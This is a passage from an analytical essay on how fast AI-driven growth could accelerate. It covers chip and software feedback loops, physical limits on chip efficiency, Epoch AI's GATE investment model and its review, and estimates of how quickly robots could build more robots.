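| 50%, with a one-year delay | 2.0 | 5.7 | 9.7 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 6.6 | 15 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 7.4 | 20 |
| None | 2.1 | 8.4 | 27 |

Progress accelerates if AI's share is above 20%, continues at a steady 35% if it is exactly 20%, and slows if it is below 20%. This threshold is one divided by the return on research, so it would be 38% with the Intel-only return of 2.6.

Research requires experiments, which is one reason to expect thinking's share of research effort to be well below 100%. The spending that Bloom and colleagues counted paid for equipment and laboratories as well as salaries, so the historical return reflects doubling all of these together, whereas AI supplies only the thinking. Forethought accepts that counting thinking alone would bring the return down from 5, but still expects it to exceed 1. By the formula above, it does if thinking makes up more than a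 fifth of research effort.

The formula also assumes that thinking can replace experiments fairly easily. If it can't, the share stops being constant, and each additional AI researcher contributes less. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal starting weights, an unlimited supply of AI researchers could at most double research effort until someone built more laboratories.

The rows with a delay allow a year for an improvement to reach the chips that AI runs on. The delay matters little at first but a great deal later, because no loop can double every month if each cycle takes a year. A year may be too short for improvements that need new factories. A new design also doesn't improve chips already in use, so companies have to replace much of their stock before they get the full benefit.

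Some past progress in chips came from research outside the chip industry. Bloom and colleagues give the example of an advance in materials science that leads to a better chip. Such spillovers make past chip research look more productive than it was. An AI workforce limited to chip companies would have to do some of that outside research itself.

The row for 50% with a delay seems closest to what a chip technology loop could do with frozen software, though the 50% and the delay are both assumptions. In that row, a 200-fold improvement takes about 10 years. It would take 15 years with steady growth at the historical rate and ever more human researchers.

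### How much better chips can get

CMOS, the standard transistor technology, may have room for only about another 200-fold improvement in energy efficiency, a figure that Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) takes from Epoch AI. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, estimates a range of 50- to 1,000-fold. By comparison, modern processors do roughly a quadrillion times as much computation per unit of energy as the ENIAC, a computer of 1946. Shrinking transistors has been the traditional route to better chips, but it will probably stop by the time their key dimensions reach 0.7 nanometres, according to Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*.

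Further gains would need a different kind of hardware. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit of information, allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. Combining two 8-bit numbers into one erases 8 bits, plus a few more in intermediate steps. Forethought rounds the total to 10, which gives a ceiling of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10^13, which leaves room for an improvement of about 3 million times.

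Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go beyond this limit. Splitting Infinity's *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, a blog post on possible successors to today's chips, is sceptical. It describes the designs as more complicated, with errors that are harder to correct, and sees much less benefit on Earth than in space, where energy is expensive and heat is hard to get rid of. For a takeoff over a decade or so with slowly improving algorithms, 200 is the safer number because it is based on hardware that exists, while nobody knows how to make the hardware needed for 3 million. If 200 is right, improvement in chip technology alone could accelerate for only a few years before it began to run out.

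These limits apply to energy rather than price, but energy makes up much of the cost of an AI worker. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, running a chip for three years costs as much in electricity as buying it. Making the chip free would therefore only halve the cost of an AI worker. Larger savings would need more efficient chips or cheaper power.

Chip production has far more room to grow, though energy limits it too. Forethought estimates that AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could rise 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could increase total energy capture another 3,000-fold, which would give AI chips 300,000 times as much energy in total. If AI data centres already use about 1% of electricity, as 80,000 Hours reports, the combined factor is between 30,000 and 90,000. Capturing all the sun's energy in space would allow a further billionfold increase.

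The speed limits are harder to estimate. Forethought suggests that effective compute might eventually double every day, about 100 times as fast as in recent years. As evidence for chip production, it points out that fruit flies, including their brains, can double in number within days. It acknowledges that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software and that flexible computing hardware might take longer to make.

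### How the loops combine

The loops also strengthen one another. Better software makes AI better at designing chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers to improve software. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model this as an innovation network, in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive.

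Their model contains two kinds of feedback. Technological feedback goes directly from one research sector to another, as when a better chip lets an AI company run more experiments. Economic feedback occurs when better technology raises output and the higher output pays for more research. If the two kinds of feedback together overcome diminishing returns to ideas, growth becomes explosive, by which they mean that the growth rate keeps rising.

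A small network with two research sectors shows what this condition involves. Write effective compute as

effective compute = software efficiency × chip performance per dollar × spending on chips

If human research effort stays fixed, growth accelerates when

s + c + e > 1

Here s is AI's share of software research times the return on that research, and c is the same product for chip research. The economic term, e, is the percentage by which chip spending rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Each term measures the further percentage increase in effective compute that results from a 1% increase. If these further increases total more than 1%, growth speeds up. Erdil and Besiroglu's condition, d + λ/β > 1, has the same form, with a single research sector.

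Larger networks can have more feedback loops. Cunningham and colleagues, who build on the 2026 model, show how to add up their effects. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so one small elasticity weakens the whole loop. Technology accelerates if the strengths of all the loops that pass through it add up to more than one.

The small network also shows how much chip research AI would need to do when software contributes little:

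| Software (s) | Economic feedback (e) | AI's share of chip research needed, if the return is 5 | Share needed, if the return is 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | none | none |
| 0.4 | 0 | 12% | 23% |
| 0 | 0 | 20% | 38% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 2% | 4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 10% | 19% |
| 0 | 0.95 | 1% | 2% |

Even with no contribution from software, chip research alone can produce acceleration if AI does enough of it. Economic feedback also contributes, and it grows as AI takes over more of the economy. While AI does only a few jobs, a 1% increase in effective compute hardly affects total output, so e is small. (Outside investors can raise chip spending faster than this for a while, as they have been doing.) If machines could do all the work, e would be close to the exponent on machines in the growth models, which is about 0.95 based on today's resource share. Even a little chip research by AI would then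 be enough for acceleration. Slow progress in algorithms may therefore delay an accelerating takeoff without preventing it.

The condition does not determine how soon growth would accelerate. If the terms add up to 1.05, growth may take decades to speed up noticeably, and chip technology may reach its physical limits first.

In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, based on trends in AI progress, output becomes infinite (a singularity) within six years if AI fully automates software research and does 5% of the research in other sectors. This six-year figure is of little use for predicting a takeoff with slow algorithms, because it depends heavily on software research. In the small network above, fully automated software research contributes 1.2 on Davidson and Houlden's central estimate, while automating 5% of chip research contributes 0.25 if the return is 5. If s were only 0.4,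 economic feedback would have to supply more than 0.35 for any acceleration at all, and if s were zero, it would have to supply more than 0.75.

### Bottlenecks in the network

The analysis so far treats the strength of each loop as constant, which critics of such models doubt. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this concern for AI research, which needs both thinking and computing power for experiments. If the two are complements, meaning that neither can easily replace the other, software progress might stall for lack of chips even if AI automated all the thinking. Such a bottleneck would weaken the software loop and make the chip loops more important, because building more chips would remove the shortage.

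Chip research could face similar shortages of laboratory time and test production, which more computing power wouldn't fix. Davidson and colleagues respond that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. It would have to do so very quickly. Suppose AI makes every task it can do 100 times as productive, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If AI can do half the tasks, total research effort only doubles. It rises 9-fold if AI can do 90% of them and 50-fold at 99%. Most of the gain comes from the last few tasks, and in chip research many of those are physical and can't be automated until robots can do them.

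Cunningham and colleagues, including Basil Halperin, who co-wrote the 2026 model, have tried to measure how strong the software feedback is now. They use Epoch AI's capabilities index, which scores AI models on a common scale. They calculate that, with compute held fixed, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual gain at about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on AI engineers' reports of how much the tools help them.

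The calculation is rough, and self-reported productivity is weak evidence. The gain also seems to be rising, so the software loop could pass the threshold soon. For now, the measurement is consistent with software feedback that adds to progress but cannot sustain acceleration alone.

They also raise the possibility that AI might become very good at the narrow skills that improve scores on AI research benchmarks without improving much at anything else. The link from software to the other sectors in the network would then be weak. AI companies could make rapid progress in algorithms by their own measures, while chip designers and robot makers saw little benefit.

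## GATE: a simulation of investment in computing power

The network models show when progress in chips and algorithms can accelerate, but they take spending on chips as given or tie it to output by a fixed rule. GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, instead calculates how much an economy would choose to spend. Epoch AI released it in March 2025, along with a website where users can change the settings. On the default settings, the world immediately puts about a fifth of its output into AI, and its economy grows by 23% in 2027. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025), two of GATE's developers, call that growth rate far too aggressive to be plausible. They use GATE to study what drives a takeoff and how large the effects might be, not to make forecasts.

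*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) has three modules. The first turns spending into effective compute, the second uses that compute to automate tasks, and the third turns the automated tasks into output, part of which pays for more AI.

GATE's closest predecessor is the framework in Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Davidson estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. To do this, he estimated how much more effective compute the second kind of AI would need, and how quickly higher spending, more computing power per dollar, and better algorithms would supply it. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives his answer as about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a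 year after that. GATE keeps the idea of a gap in effective compute and adds a full economy around it. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, thought it showed better than earlier takeoff models how income from automation pays for new chip factories.

### From spending to effective compute

The economy in GATE can invest in chips, research into better chips, or research into better algorithms. Only better algorithms make the chips already in use more productive.

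At the start, in 2025, a dollar buys enough hardware for 10^18 operations a year, based on an Nvidia H100 chip at about $40,000. The stock available for running AI can do 10^28 operations a year, and 30% of it wears out or becomes obsolete annually. Buying chips quickly costs extra:

cost ÷ list price = ((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) ÷ 8x

Here x is the amount of computing power added in a year, as a share of the existing stock. The 2 is an adjustment time in years, based on how long it takes to build a chip factory. The exponent of 4 reflects a judgement that chip supply is much harder to expand than supply in other industries.

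| Added in a year, as a share of the stock | Growth of the stock after wear | Cost relative to list price |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −20% | 1.3× |
| 30% | 0% | 2.3× |
| 50% | 20% | 3.8× |
| 100% | 70% | 10× |
| 200% | 170% | 39× |

For other capital the penalty is much milder. Adding as much in a year as the economy already has costs only 50% extra.

The default penalty for chips looks too strong. According to Trammell and Korinek's figures, the stock of Nvidia chips doubles every ten months. By this formula, growth that fast should cost about 12 times the list price, yet companies have achieved it while paying roughly GATE's base price. They may not be able to sustain it at a hundred times the present scale, where the penalty matters most.

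Research follows Jones's equation, with money as the input:

growth rate of S = 70% × r^0.14 ÷ S^0.32

growth rate of H = 27.5% × r^0.14 ÷ H^0.077

S is the efficiency of software and H is the computing power a dollar buys, both starting at 1. In each equation, r is research spending relative to its starting level, which is $5 billion a year for software and $100 billion a year for hardware. So at first S doubles every year and H doubles every two and a half years.

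Research spending has a weak effect on the pace of progress in both hardware and software efficiency. Raising it tenfold speeds up progress by only 38%, because the developers assume that research labour grows less than proportionally with spending, and progress less than proportionally with labour. A lasting doubling of research spending eventually yields 1.8 doublings of hardware efficiency but only 0.44 doublings of software efficiency.

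Hardware and software progress also slow as they approach their ceilings, which are 100,000 times the starting level for hardware and 10,000 times for software (the paper also mentions 100,000 for software). When software reaches 100 times its starting efficiency, halfway to the 10,000-fold ceiling on a logarithmic scale, the ceiling alone has halved its growth rate.

With these settings, GATE can hardly produce a software intelligence explosion. Its AI workers don't do research directly, so better software speeds up research only by making the economy richer. Potlogea and Ho note that software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as 1,000%. GATE is therefore mostly a model of takeoff through chips, even without an added assumption that software improves slowly.

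### From effective compute to automated tasks

GATE lines up all the tasks in the economy from easiest to hardest for AI. How far along the line AI can get depends on C, the effective compute that has gone into training the largest model:

share of tasks AI can do = 10% + 90% × (log C − 30.5) ÷ 6

The logarithm is to base 10. The formula applies from 10^30.5 operations, where the share starts to rise above 10%, to 10^36.5, where it reaches 100%. Each tenfold increase in that range adds 15 percentage points to the share.

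At the start of the simulation, the largest training run is 5 × 10^25 operations, far below either figure. However, AI can make up for less training by using more compute to perform each task. The default settings allow up to 100,000 times more running compute, which is equivalent to about 300 times more training. New tasks can therefore be automated with a training run of 10^28 operations, and the world's AI chips can already do that many in a year. Since the simulated economy can use any share of those chips for a single run, automation can begin almost immediately.

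The figure of 10^36.5 comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra that used the human brain and evolution as guides. It is very uncertain, and GATE lets users choose any value from 10^33 to 10^41. That 100-million-fold range is far wider than the maximum gain from software, which is 10,000-fold.

In GATE, once AI can do a task, compute can be used to run "digital workers" for it. A digital worker on the easiest task needs 10^15 operations a year. The requirement rises smoothly to 10^24 for the hardest task, about 30 times the brain estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu used.

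The third module combines people and digital workers with capital:

Y = A × W^0.65 × K^0.35

W is the combined amount of work done across all tasks. Tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. If AI goes from doing 10% of tasks to 50%, and digital workers are plentiful, output from the same capital rises at most 2.6-fold. Part of that gain comes from people moving into the remaining tasks. If they stop working instead, output rises only 1.8-fold.

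### What a dollar of chips earns

If the world adds as many chips in a year as it already has and pays ten times the list price, a dollar buys 10^17 operations a year. Potlogea and Ho put world labour income at about $50 trillion, or about $14,000 for each of the 3.6 billion workers in the model. A digital worker on a newly automated task is worth roughly as much as the person who was doing it.

| Difficulty of the task | Cost of one digital worker | Yearly output per dollar spent |
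|---|---|---|
| 30th percentile | $5 | $2,800 |
| 50th percentile | $320 | $44 |
| 70th percentile | $20,000 | $0.70 |
| 90th percentile | $1.3 million | $0.01 |
| Hardest | $10 million | $0.001 |

The table uses the starting efficiency of chips and software, and it assumes a model trained well enough to do each task without extra thinking time.

For a task of medium difficulty, a dollar spent on chips pays for about a three-hundredth of a digital worker, and that fraction adds $44 of output a year. If the economy spends a fifth of that output on chips, it buys about $9 worth the following year, and these add more output in turn.

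The $44 return falls to about $1 once a task has ten times as many workers as before. An extra worker is then worth about 45 times less, because other tasks now limit production. This makes it more attractive to use compute for training, which lets AI do the next-hardest tasks. But on much harder tasks, digital workers cost far more than they earn. Chips and algorithms together have to improve about 100-fold before a dollar spent on a task at the 90th percentile of difficulty brings in a dollar a year.

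### The default run

An imaginary planner decides how to divide output between consumption, chips, the two kinds of research and other capital, and how to divide compute between training and running AI. The planner aims to maximise people's wellbeing from consumption over the long run, discounted at 5% a year. Each time consumption per person doubles, an extra dollar of consumption adds 63% less wellbeing.

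No formula gives the best plan, so a computer starts from a guess and adjusts it repeatedly until the plan stops improving. This method can go wrong, and Epoch AI's documentation advises users who get an odd result to change the settings slightly and check whether the result still appears.

With the model's default settings, the planner invests heavily before AI earns much. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that announced the model, reports that the planner immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI development. Potlogea and Ho later put the best amount to invest in 2025 at $25 trillion. If full automation lets AI do $50 trillion worth of work a year, reaching it six months sooner is worth about $25 trillion.

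Growth rises long before AI can do every task. It can exceed 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% when the share is between 50% and 70%. Epoch AI expects the gains to arrive over roughly a decade. According to its announcement, the economy can consistently build up enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even with modest returns to research on chips and algorithms. The announcement gives no single date for full automation.

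GATE holds all technology outside AI constant. After full automation, growth therefore comes mainly from adding digital workers and ordinary capital, and it levels off at a high rate, whereas in the research models it keeps accelerating.

### Adding investor doubt and labour frictions

Epoch AI built three optional features to make the model less aggressive. One makes the planner undervalue research, to reflect that companies can't capture all the benefits of their discoveries. Another makes the planner unsure how far automation can go. The third stops displaced workers from moving to other tasks.

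Potlogea and Ho switched on all three. In their settings, the planner saw only a tenth of the effect of research spending and assigned a 50% chance to AI never doing more than 30% of tasks. Growth was then 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, comparable with East Asia's fastest years in the twentieth century. It still passed 30% a year around full automation.

Investment barely changed when the planner undervalued research, but adding doubt about automation cut the initial share of world output invested in AI from 24% to about 15%. Anyone who thinks half the money might go into machines that never automate more than 30% of tasks would probably want to start with less than that. But in the model, waiting means giving up trillions of dollars a year if full automation turns out to be possible.

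Potlogea and Ho also tried making tasks much harder to substitute for one another, but this usually didn't prevent the acceleration. In all these tests, they still assumed that AI can eventually do every task, given enough compute. Models in which some tasks take much longer to automate can give very different results.

### When software improves slowly

The finding that most tasks become automatable within two decades includes cases with modest returns to research, but it doesn't isolate the effect of software. The equations give a rough idea of that effect in a scenario where chip spending jumps to 10% of world output, or $11 trillion a year, and then grows by 20% a year. In this scenario, research funding rises tenfold and stays there, half of all compute goes to training, and AI uses as much extra thinking time as the model allows.

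| Software progress | Years until AI can do half of tasks | 90% of tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| Half the default speed | 3.5 | 10 | 12 |
| None | 4.5 | 14 | 18 |

This calculation uses GATE's equations but isn't a run of the full model, because the planner can't revise the spending. A planner facing slow software might buy more chips to compensate, or delay buying them because each chip would do less.

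Halving the rate of software progress adds only about two years, since most of the growth in effective compute comes from chips. Over the first ten years, the computing power of the chip stock grows 26,000-fold, while software progress at its default rate multiplies effective compute by about another 40. If software doesn't improve at all, the economy has to make up that factor of 40 with hardware, which takes another eight years.

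The delay depends heavily on how fast chip spending grows. If spending stays at $11 trillion a year, AI can do all tasks after about 13 years with default software progress, 16 years with half-speed progress and 30 years with none. The early results in the table also depend a lot on the sudden jump in spending. Without that jump, slow software progress would delay even the first half of tasks by more than a year or so.

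Slow software progress also keeps digital workers expensive for longer. At list price, a digital worker for the hardest task costs $1 million at the start. With default software progress, it takes about 5 years for that cost to fall below the $14,000 a year that an average person earns. It takes 7 years if software progresses at half that speed, and 17 if it doesn't progress at all. These figures assume a fully trained model. When AI first becomes able to do the hardest tasks, it may need 100,000 times more compute to run than a fully trained model, so using it for those tasks would become cost-effective only some years after the dates in the table.

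### Tasks that need a body

GATE does not include robots. In the model, the only difference between writing a contract and laying bricks is that one may be harder than the other, and software alone can do both with enough compute.

Adding robots would greatly reduce the returns. On a task of medium difficulty, a digital worker costs $320 and returns $44 for each dollar spent. If the task also needs a robot at $100,000, the industrial price that Erdil and Besiroglu mention, the return falls to 14 cents per dollar. Better algorithms would hardly help, because almost all the money is spent on the robot.

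The developers say they left out physical tasks partly because nobody has good measurements of what those tasks are worth or how robot production would work. They add that training AI for physical work may need data that is expensive to collect. These omissions may not matter much for desk work, but they probably make automation of the whole economy happen too fast in GATE. Full automation in the model is best read as the point when AI could do every task if the necessary robots already existed.

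However, GATE also leaves out progress in other technologies. If AI invented better robots or cheaper power stations, growth would be faster than GATE shows, particularly after full automation.

### Golub's review

The economist Ben Golub reviewed the model for Epoch AI and recommended publishing the paper after revisions. He thought its detailed treatment of hardware and software would become a benchmark for economists. He disagreed mainly with the idea that an economy accumulates digital workers. He argued that it accumulates algorithms and specialised equipment, while the workers are copies of a program that companies switch on and off as needed. The distinction doesn't change the equations much, but it makes clear that growth depends on the supply of equipment.

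Golub's most important criticism was that GATE fixes how well people and AI complement each other. An AI system might at first do routine work that makes experienced staff more valuable, and later manage or replace them. He suspected that many of the model's qualitative results could be fragile if this elasticity of substitution changed over time or differed across the economy. Potlogea and Ho's tests with stronger bottlenecks address only part of the criticism, because each test still used one fixed value throughout. GATE also leaves out new tasks that people might do once AI takes over the old ones.

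He also wanted a clearer explanation of how larger models save compute. Companies generally charge more per word of output for their largest models, but GATE assumes that a larger model can still be cheaper for a difficult task, presumably because it reaches the answer more directly. If that saving is smaller than assumed, training becomes less valuable and the later tasks cost more to automate.

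Golub pointed out that complete, competitive markets would make the same investment choices as the planner, except where the benefits of research spill over to others. So using a planner doesn't by itself explain why real companies spend so much less. He suggested adding taxes and subsidies, and noted that companies might even spend too much on AI, because they race for dominance and the risks they create fall on others.

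### Modelled and actual spending

GATE starts with about $200 billion a year of spending on computing power, based on what large AI companies spent in 2024. According to its announcement, 10% of world output was about 50 times the spending at the time. Spending has since risen quickly. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Not all of that is for AI, and other companies also buy chips, but the figure gives a reasonable sense of scale.

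| | Yearly investment | Share of a $110 trillion world economy |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI companies, 2024 | $200 billion | 0.2% |
| Four largest US spenders, planned for 2026 | $725 billion | 0.7% |
| GATE, with undervalued research and investor doubt | about $16 trillion | 15% |
| GATE, default | $20–25 trillion | 20–24% |

The 2026 plans are about a thirtieth of the default amount. If spending kept doubling every year from $725 billion, it would reach $20 trillion around 2031.

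Potlogea and Ho say they don't know why the gap is so large. They suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, may be put off by uncertainty, or may assume the future will resemble the past. They also accept that investors may be seeing something the model gets wrong. They still treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but say this has to be weighed against the harm AI could cause. They recommend moderate confidence in an acceleration and think both near-certainty and near-total scepticism are mistaken.

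The gap is at least as good a reason to doubt GATE's default settings. A real investor can't order $20 trillion of chips in a year because the factories to make them don't exist, and GATE represents that shortage only as a higher price. The cost of robots, one of Potlogea and Ho's possible explanations, is another good reason to invest less. An investor who expects every machine doing physical work to need a $100,000 body would buy far fewer chips until robots got cheaper.

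## How quickly robots could build more robots

GATE leaves out robots, and paying for robot bodies would greatly reduce its returns on automating physical work. But if robots can build robots, growth depends on how long a stock of robots and factories takes to double. *The Industrial Explosion*, which Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call a rough research note, estimates that the first doubling would take about a year with today's physical technology.

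Their estimate assumes plenty of AI workers as capable as top human professionals, but none smarter, so it also applies if algorithms stop improving once AI reaches that level. But AI must first learn to control robot bodies, which is largely a software problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. Slow algorithmic progress could therefore delay the first doubling by years.

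Davidson and Hadshar expect three stages. First, AI directs human workers. Next, robots replace those workers, and automated factories make the parts for more robots and more factories. Finally, nanotechnology uses machines on the scale of atoms to build almost any structure that physics allows. Davidson accepts that the economy might skip a stage.

### AI directing human workers

In the first stage, manual workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that AI can watch their work and advise them as they do it. AI could also redesign factory processes and coordinate large building projects. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to raise physical output roughly tenfold:

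| Source of the gain | Increase | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2× | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3× | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2× | People whose office jobs AI has taken switch to physical work |

The three gains multiply to 12, which they round down to 10. The first gain is already ambitious, because the "best workers" in these studies are three standard deviations above the mean, a level about one worker in 700 reaches if performance follows a bell curve.

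Commenters on *The Industrial Explosion* also doubted the third gain. Manual workers far outnumber office workers worldwide, so the manual workforce couldn't double even if every office worker switched to manual work. Metal and chemical plants already run day and night, as do most mines, so better workers there would add little without new equipment. If labour has the same weight in production as in GATE, and the stock of machines stays fixed, the three gains together raise output about 7-fold, or about 5-fold without the extra manual workers.

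The estimate could also be too low for poor countries, where workers fall much further short of the best performance elsewhere. Davidson agreed that the estimate fits the United States better. Whatever its size, the gain is mostly a one-off because AI can direct only as many people as there are, so growth can't become self-reinforcing until robots do the physical work.

### What factories produce in a year

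One way to estimate the first robot doubling is to compare the value of a factory with what it produces:

doubling time = value of the capital ÷ value added per year

According to Davidson and Hadshar, US manufacturing had $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and produced $2.6 trillion of value added (sales minus the cost of purchased materials and services), which gives a doubling time of 2.1 years.

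(The published note has two slips here. It prints this formula upside down in a summary table, along with the one for humanoids below, and it gives the dollar amounts in billions. Opportimes (2026), a trade news site citing Commerce Department data, puts manufacturing value added in 2022 at $2,650 billion. The Economic Report of the President (2025) gives $1,970.5 billion for 2013. The capital must be in trillions too, since $5.4 billion of equipment couldn't produce that much.)

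A fixed stock of machines takes 2.1 years to produce output equal to its own value. If new machines start work immediately, the stock grows by 48% a year and doubles in 1.4 years.

Davidson and Hadshar then make several adjustments. They consider construction time a small correction, because although complex factories often take more than a year to build, builders in a hurry have been faster, as when Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months. Labour makes up roughly half the cost of producing physical capital, and robots would have costs of their own, but Davidson and Hadshar expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh those costs. They also assume that AI management would make the same equipment 2 to 4 times as productive, which brings the doubling time to a year or less.

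The doubling time depends mostly on that last assumption. If robots cost half as much as the workers they replace, and a tenth of all capital wears out each year, the doubling time is 2.7 years without the productivity gain and between 6 and 13 months with it. The estimate of the gain comes from the same comparisons of workers and firms as the tenfold estimate, so if one is wrong, the other probably is too.

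The manufacturing data also leave out mines and power stations, which usually need more capital per dollar of output than factories do. This weakens Davidson's reply to critics that the calculation allows for resource costs because value added can come from mining materials as well as from assembling them. However, Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* reports that estimates from input-output tables, which cover the whole supply chain, also give a doubling time of roughly a year.

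### How long a humanoid takes to pay for itself

The other estimate starts with a single robot:

doubling time = cost of a robot ÷ value of its work per year

A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot would work three times the hours and do twice as much per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. Humanoid robots cost between $30,000 and $150,000 to make. At $100,000, a robot would pay for itself in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reaches nearly the same answer using a $50,000 salary, five times the working hours and $25,000 a year for electricity, repairs and wear.

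This robot earns 17 times as much as the one in the GATE example, which did one person's work at the world's average wage. The difference comes from US wages, longer hours and faster work.

Five months is too short, because today's robot prices include only a small charge for the factory. If a factory's cost is spread over ten years, each year's robots pay for a tenth of it. But if the number of robots has to double in one year, the economy needs a second set of factories within that year, and the charge is ten times as large. The result depends on how much of a robot's price pays for factories and tools:

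| Share of the price that pays for factories and tools | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 5 months |
| 20% | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 1.6 years |
| All of it | 2.0 years |

Rushing also costs more. New factories now take one to two years to build, and doubling the number of robots in five months would mean building factories in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar think both problems mostly disappear at a doubling time of about two years, so they raise their estimate to one to two years. They then lower it because AI would take over the office and engineering work in robot production. If that work is half the cost of a robot, the doubling time halves to a year or less.

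They are right to put less weight on this method than on the first, because it values a robot at a wage that reflects today's shortage of workers. With GATE's weights, hourly wages would fall 55% if ten times as much labour used the same equipment. That alone would lengthen the payback from five months to 11.

Both methods also assume that owners reinvest everything. Davidson pointed out in the comments that economies now reinvest only about 20% of output, and at that rate, each doubling would take five times as long. Outside investors could make up the difference while robots are a small industry, but not once they are most of the economy. A country determined to grow could also reinvest much more than 20%. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an example in which three quarters of automated factories work on building more factories, which lengthens a two-year doubling to two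 and a half years.

For comparison, solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all gone through periods of doubling about every two years, while the world's stock of robots took six years to double most recently. The note's main text gives around a year for the first doubling, but its appendix ends with "a few years". The evidence seems to support a first doubling time of one to three years if most output is reinvested.

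### Experience curves

Products tend to get cheaper as companies make more of them. In an experience curve, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Cumulative production includes every unit made so far, even those that have since worn out. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% per doubling, so it halves after about three doublings.

If humanoids followed the same curve, making 100,000 times as many as the world has made so far would cut the price by 97.5%, from $100,000 to $2,500. Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy data on robots, so they looked at other sectors:

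| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Robots, from the investment firm ARK Invest, without raw data | 1 | 50% |

They also list Moore's law at 0.2 doublings. This figure and the one for the whole economy measure research effort, not units produced, so 0.2 does not mean, as one commenter objected, that costs would fall 97% every time chip production doubled. Both figures are reciprocals of the returns on research from Bloom and colleagues. For Moore's law, 0.2 is one divided by 5, and for the whole economy, 3 is one divided by about a third. Using them for robots assumes that research on robots doubles whenever the number of robots does.

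Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robots would probably double in number one to five times before their growth rate doubled. This assumes that the cost of all machines falls along a single curve. Companies have made fewer than 100,000 humanoids, so humanoid production could double ten times and hardly change the size of the industrial economy. After that, growth would depend on the cost of mines, smelters and power stations. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that if those get cheaper more slowly, they would limit overall growth.

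### Constant and falling doubling times

Suppose the first doubling takes a year and owners reinvest everything. If robot technology doesn't improve, every later doubling also takes a year. If costs instead halve after every three doublings, the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the three after that take three months each. These groups last 3, 1.5 and 0.75 years, and if the pattern continued forever, all the doublings together would take six years.

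| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Years to 8× | Years to 64× | Years to 1,000× | Time for the next doubling | Limit of the series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9 hours | 2 years |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 6 weeks | 6 years |
| 5 | 3 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 3 months | 10 years |
| 10 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 6 months | 20 years |
| Frozen robot technology | 3 | 6 | 10 | 1 year | none |

The limits are only mathematical, since no economy can become infinitely large. If costs fell smoothly instead of in steps, the six years would shrink to just under five. If owners reinvested only 20% of output, every time in the table would be five times as long, so reaching 1,000× would take 27 years in the middle case and 50 years with frozen technology.

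The speed of learning makes little difference in the first few years unless costs halve with every doubling. If it takes three or more doublings to halve costs, the machine stock grows 8-fold in three years, the same as if robot technology didn't improve. The early path therefore depends more on whether the initial doubling time is one year or three than on the experience curve.

The accelerating rows are compatible with a complete halt in algorithmic progress, since AI workers could still improve robots and factories.

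However, experience curves describe costs, and halving the cost of a factory doesn't necessarily halve the time it takes to build. Suppose every machine takes a year to build no matter how cheap it becomes. If costs fall to an eighth of their initial level, the doubling time falls from 1.6 years to six months. Without the construction lag, it would fall from a year to about six weeks. An economy has to make construction faster as well as cheaper to double in days or weeks.

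### Comparisons with living things

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how quickly the number of robots could eventually double by comparing them with fruit flies, whose populations can double within days, and rats, which take about six weeks. Simpler organisms can be much faster, with duckweed, a floating plant, doubling its mass in under 48 hours and one species of bacterium reportedly doubling in under ten minutes. But bacteria are probably too simple to build complex machines, so Davidson and Hadshar prefer animals with brains.

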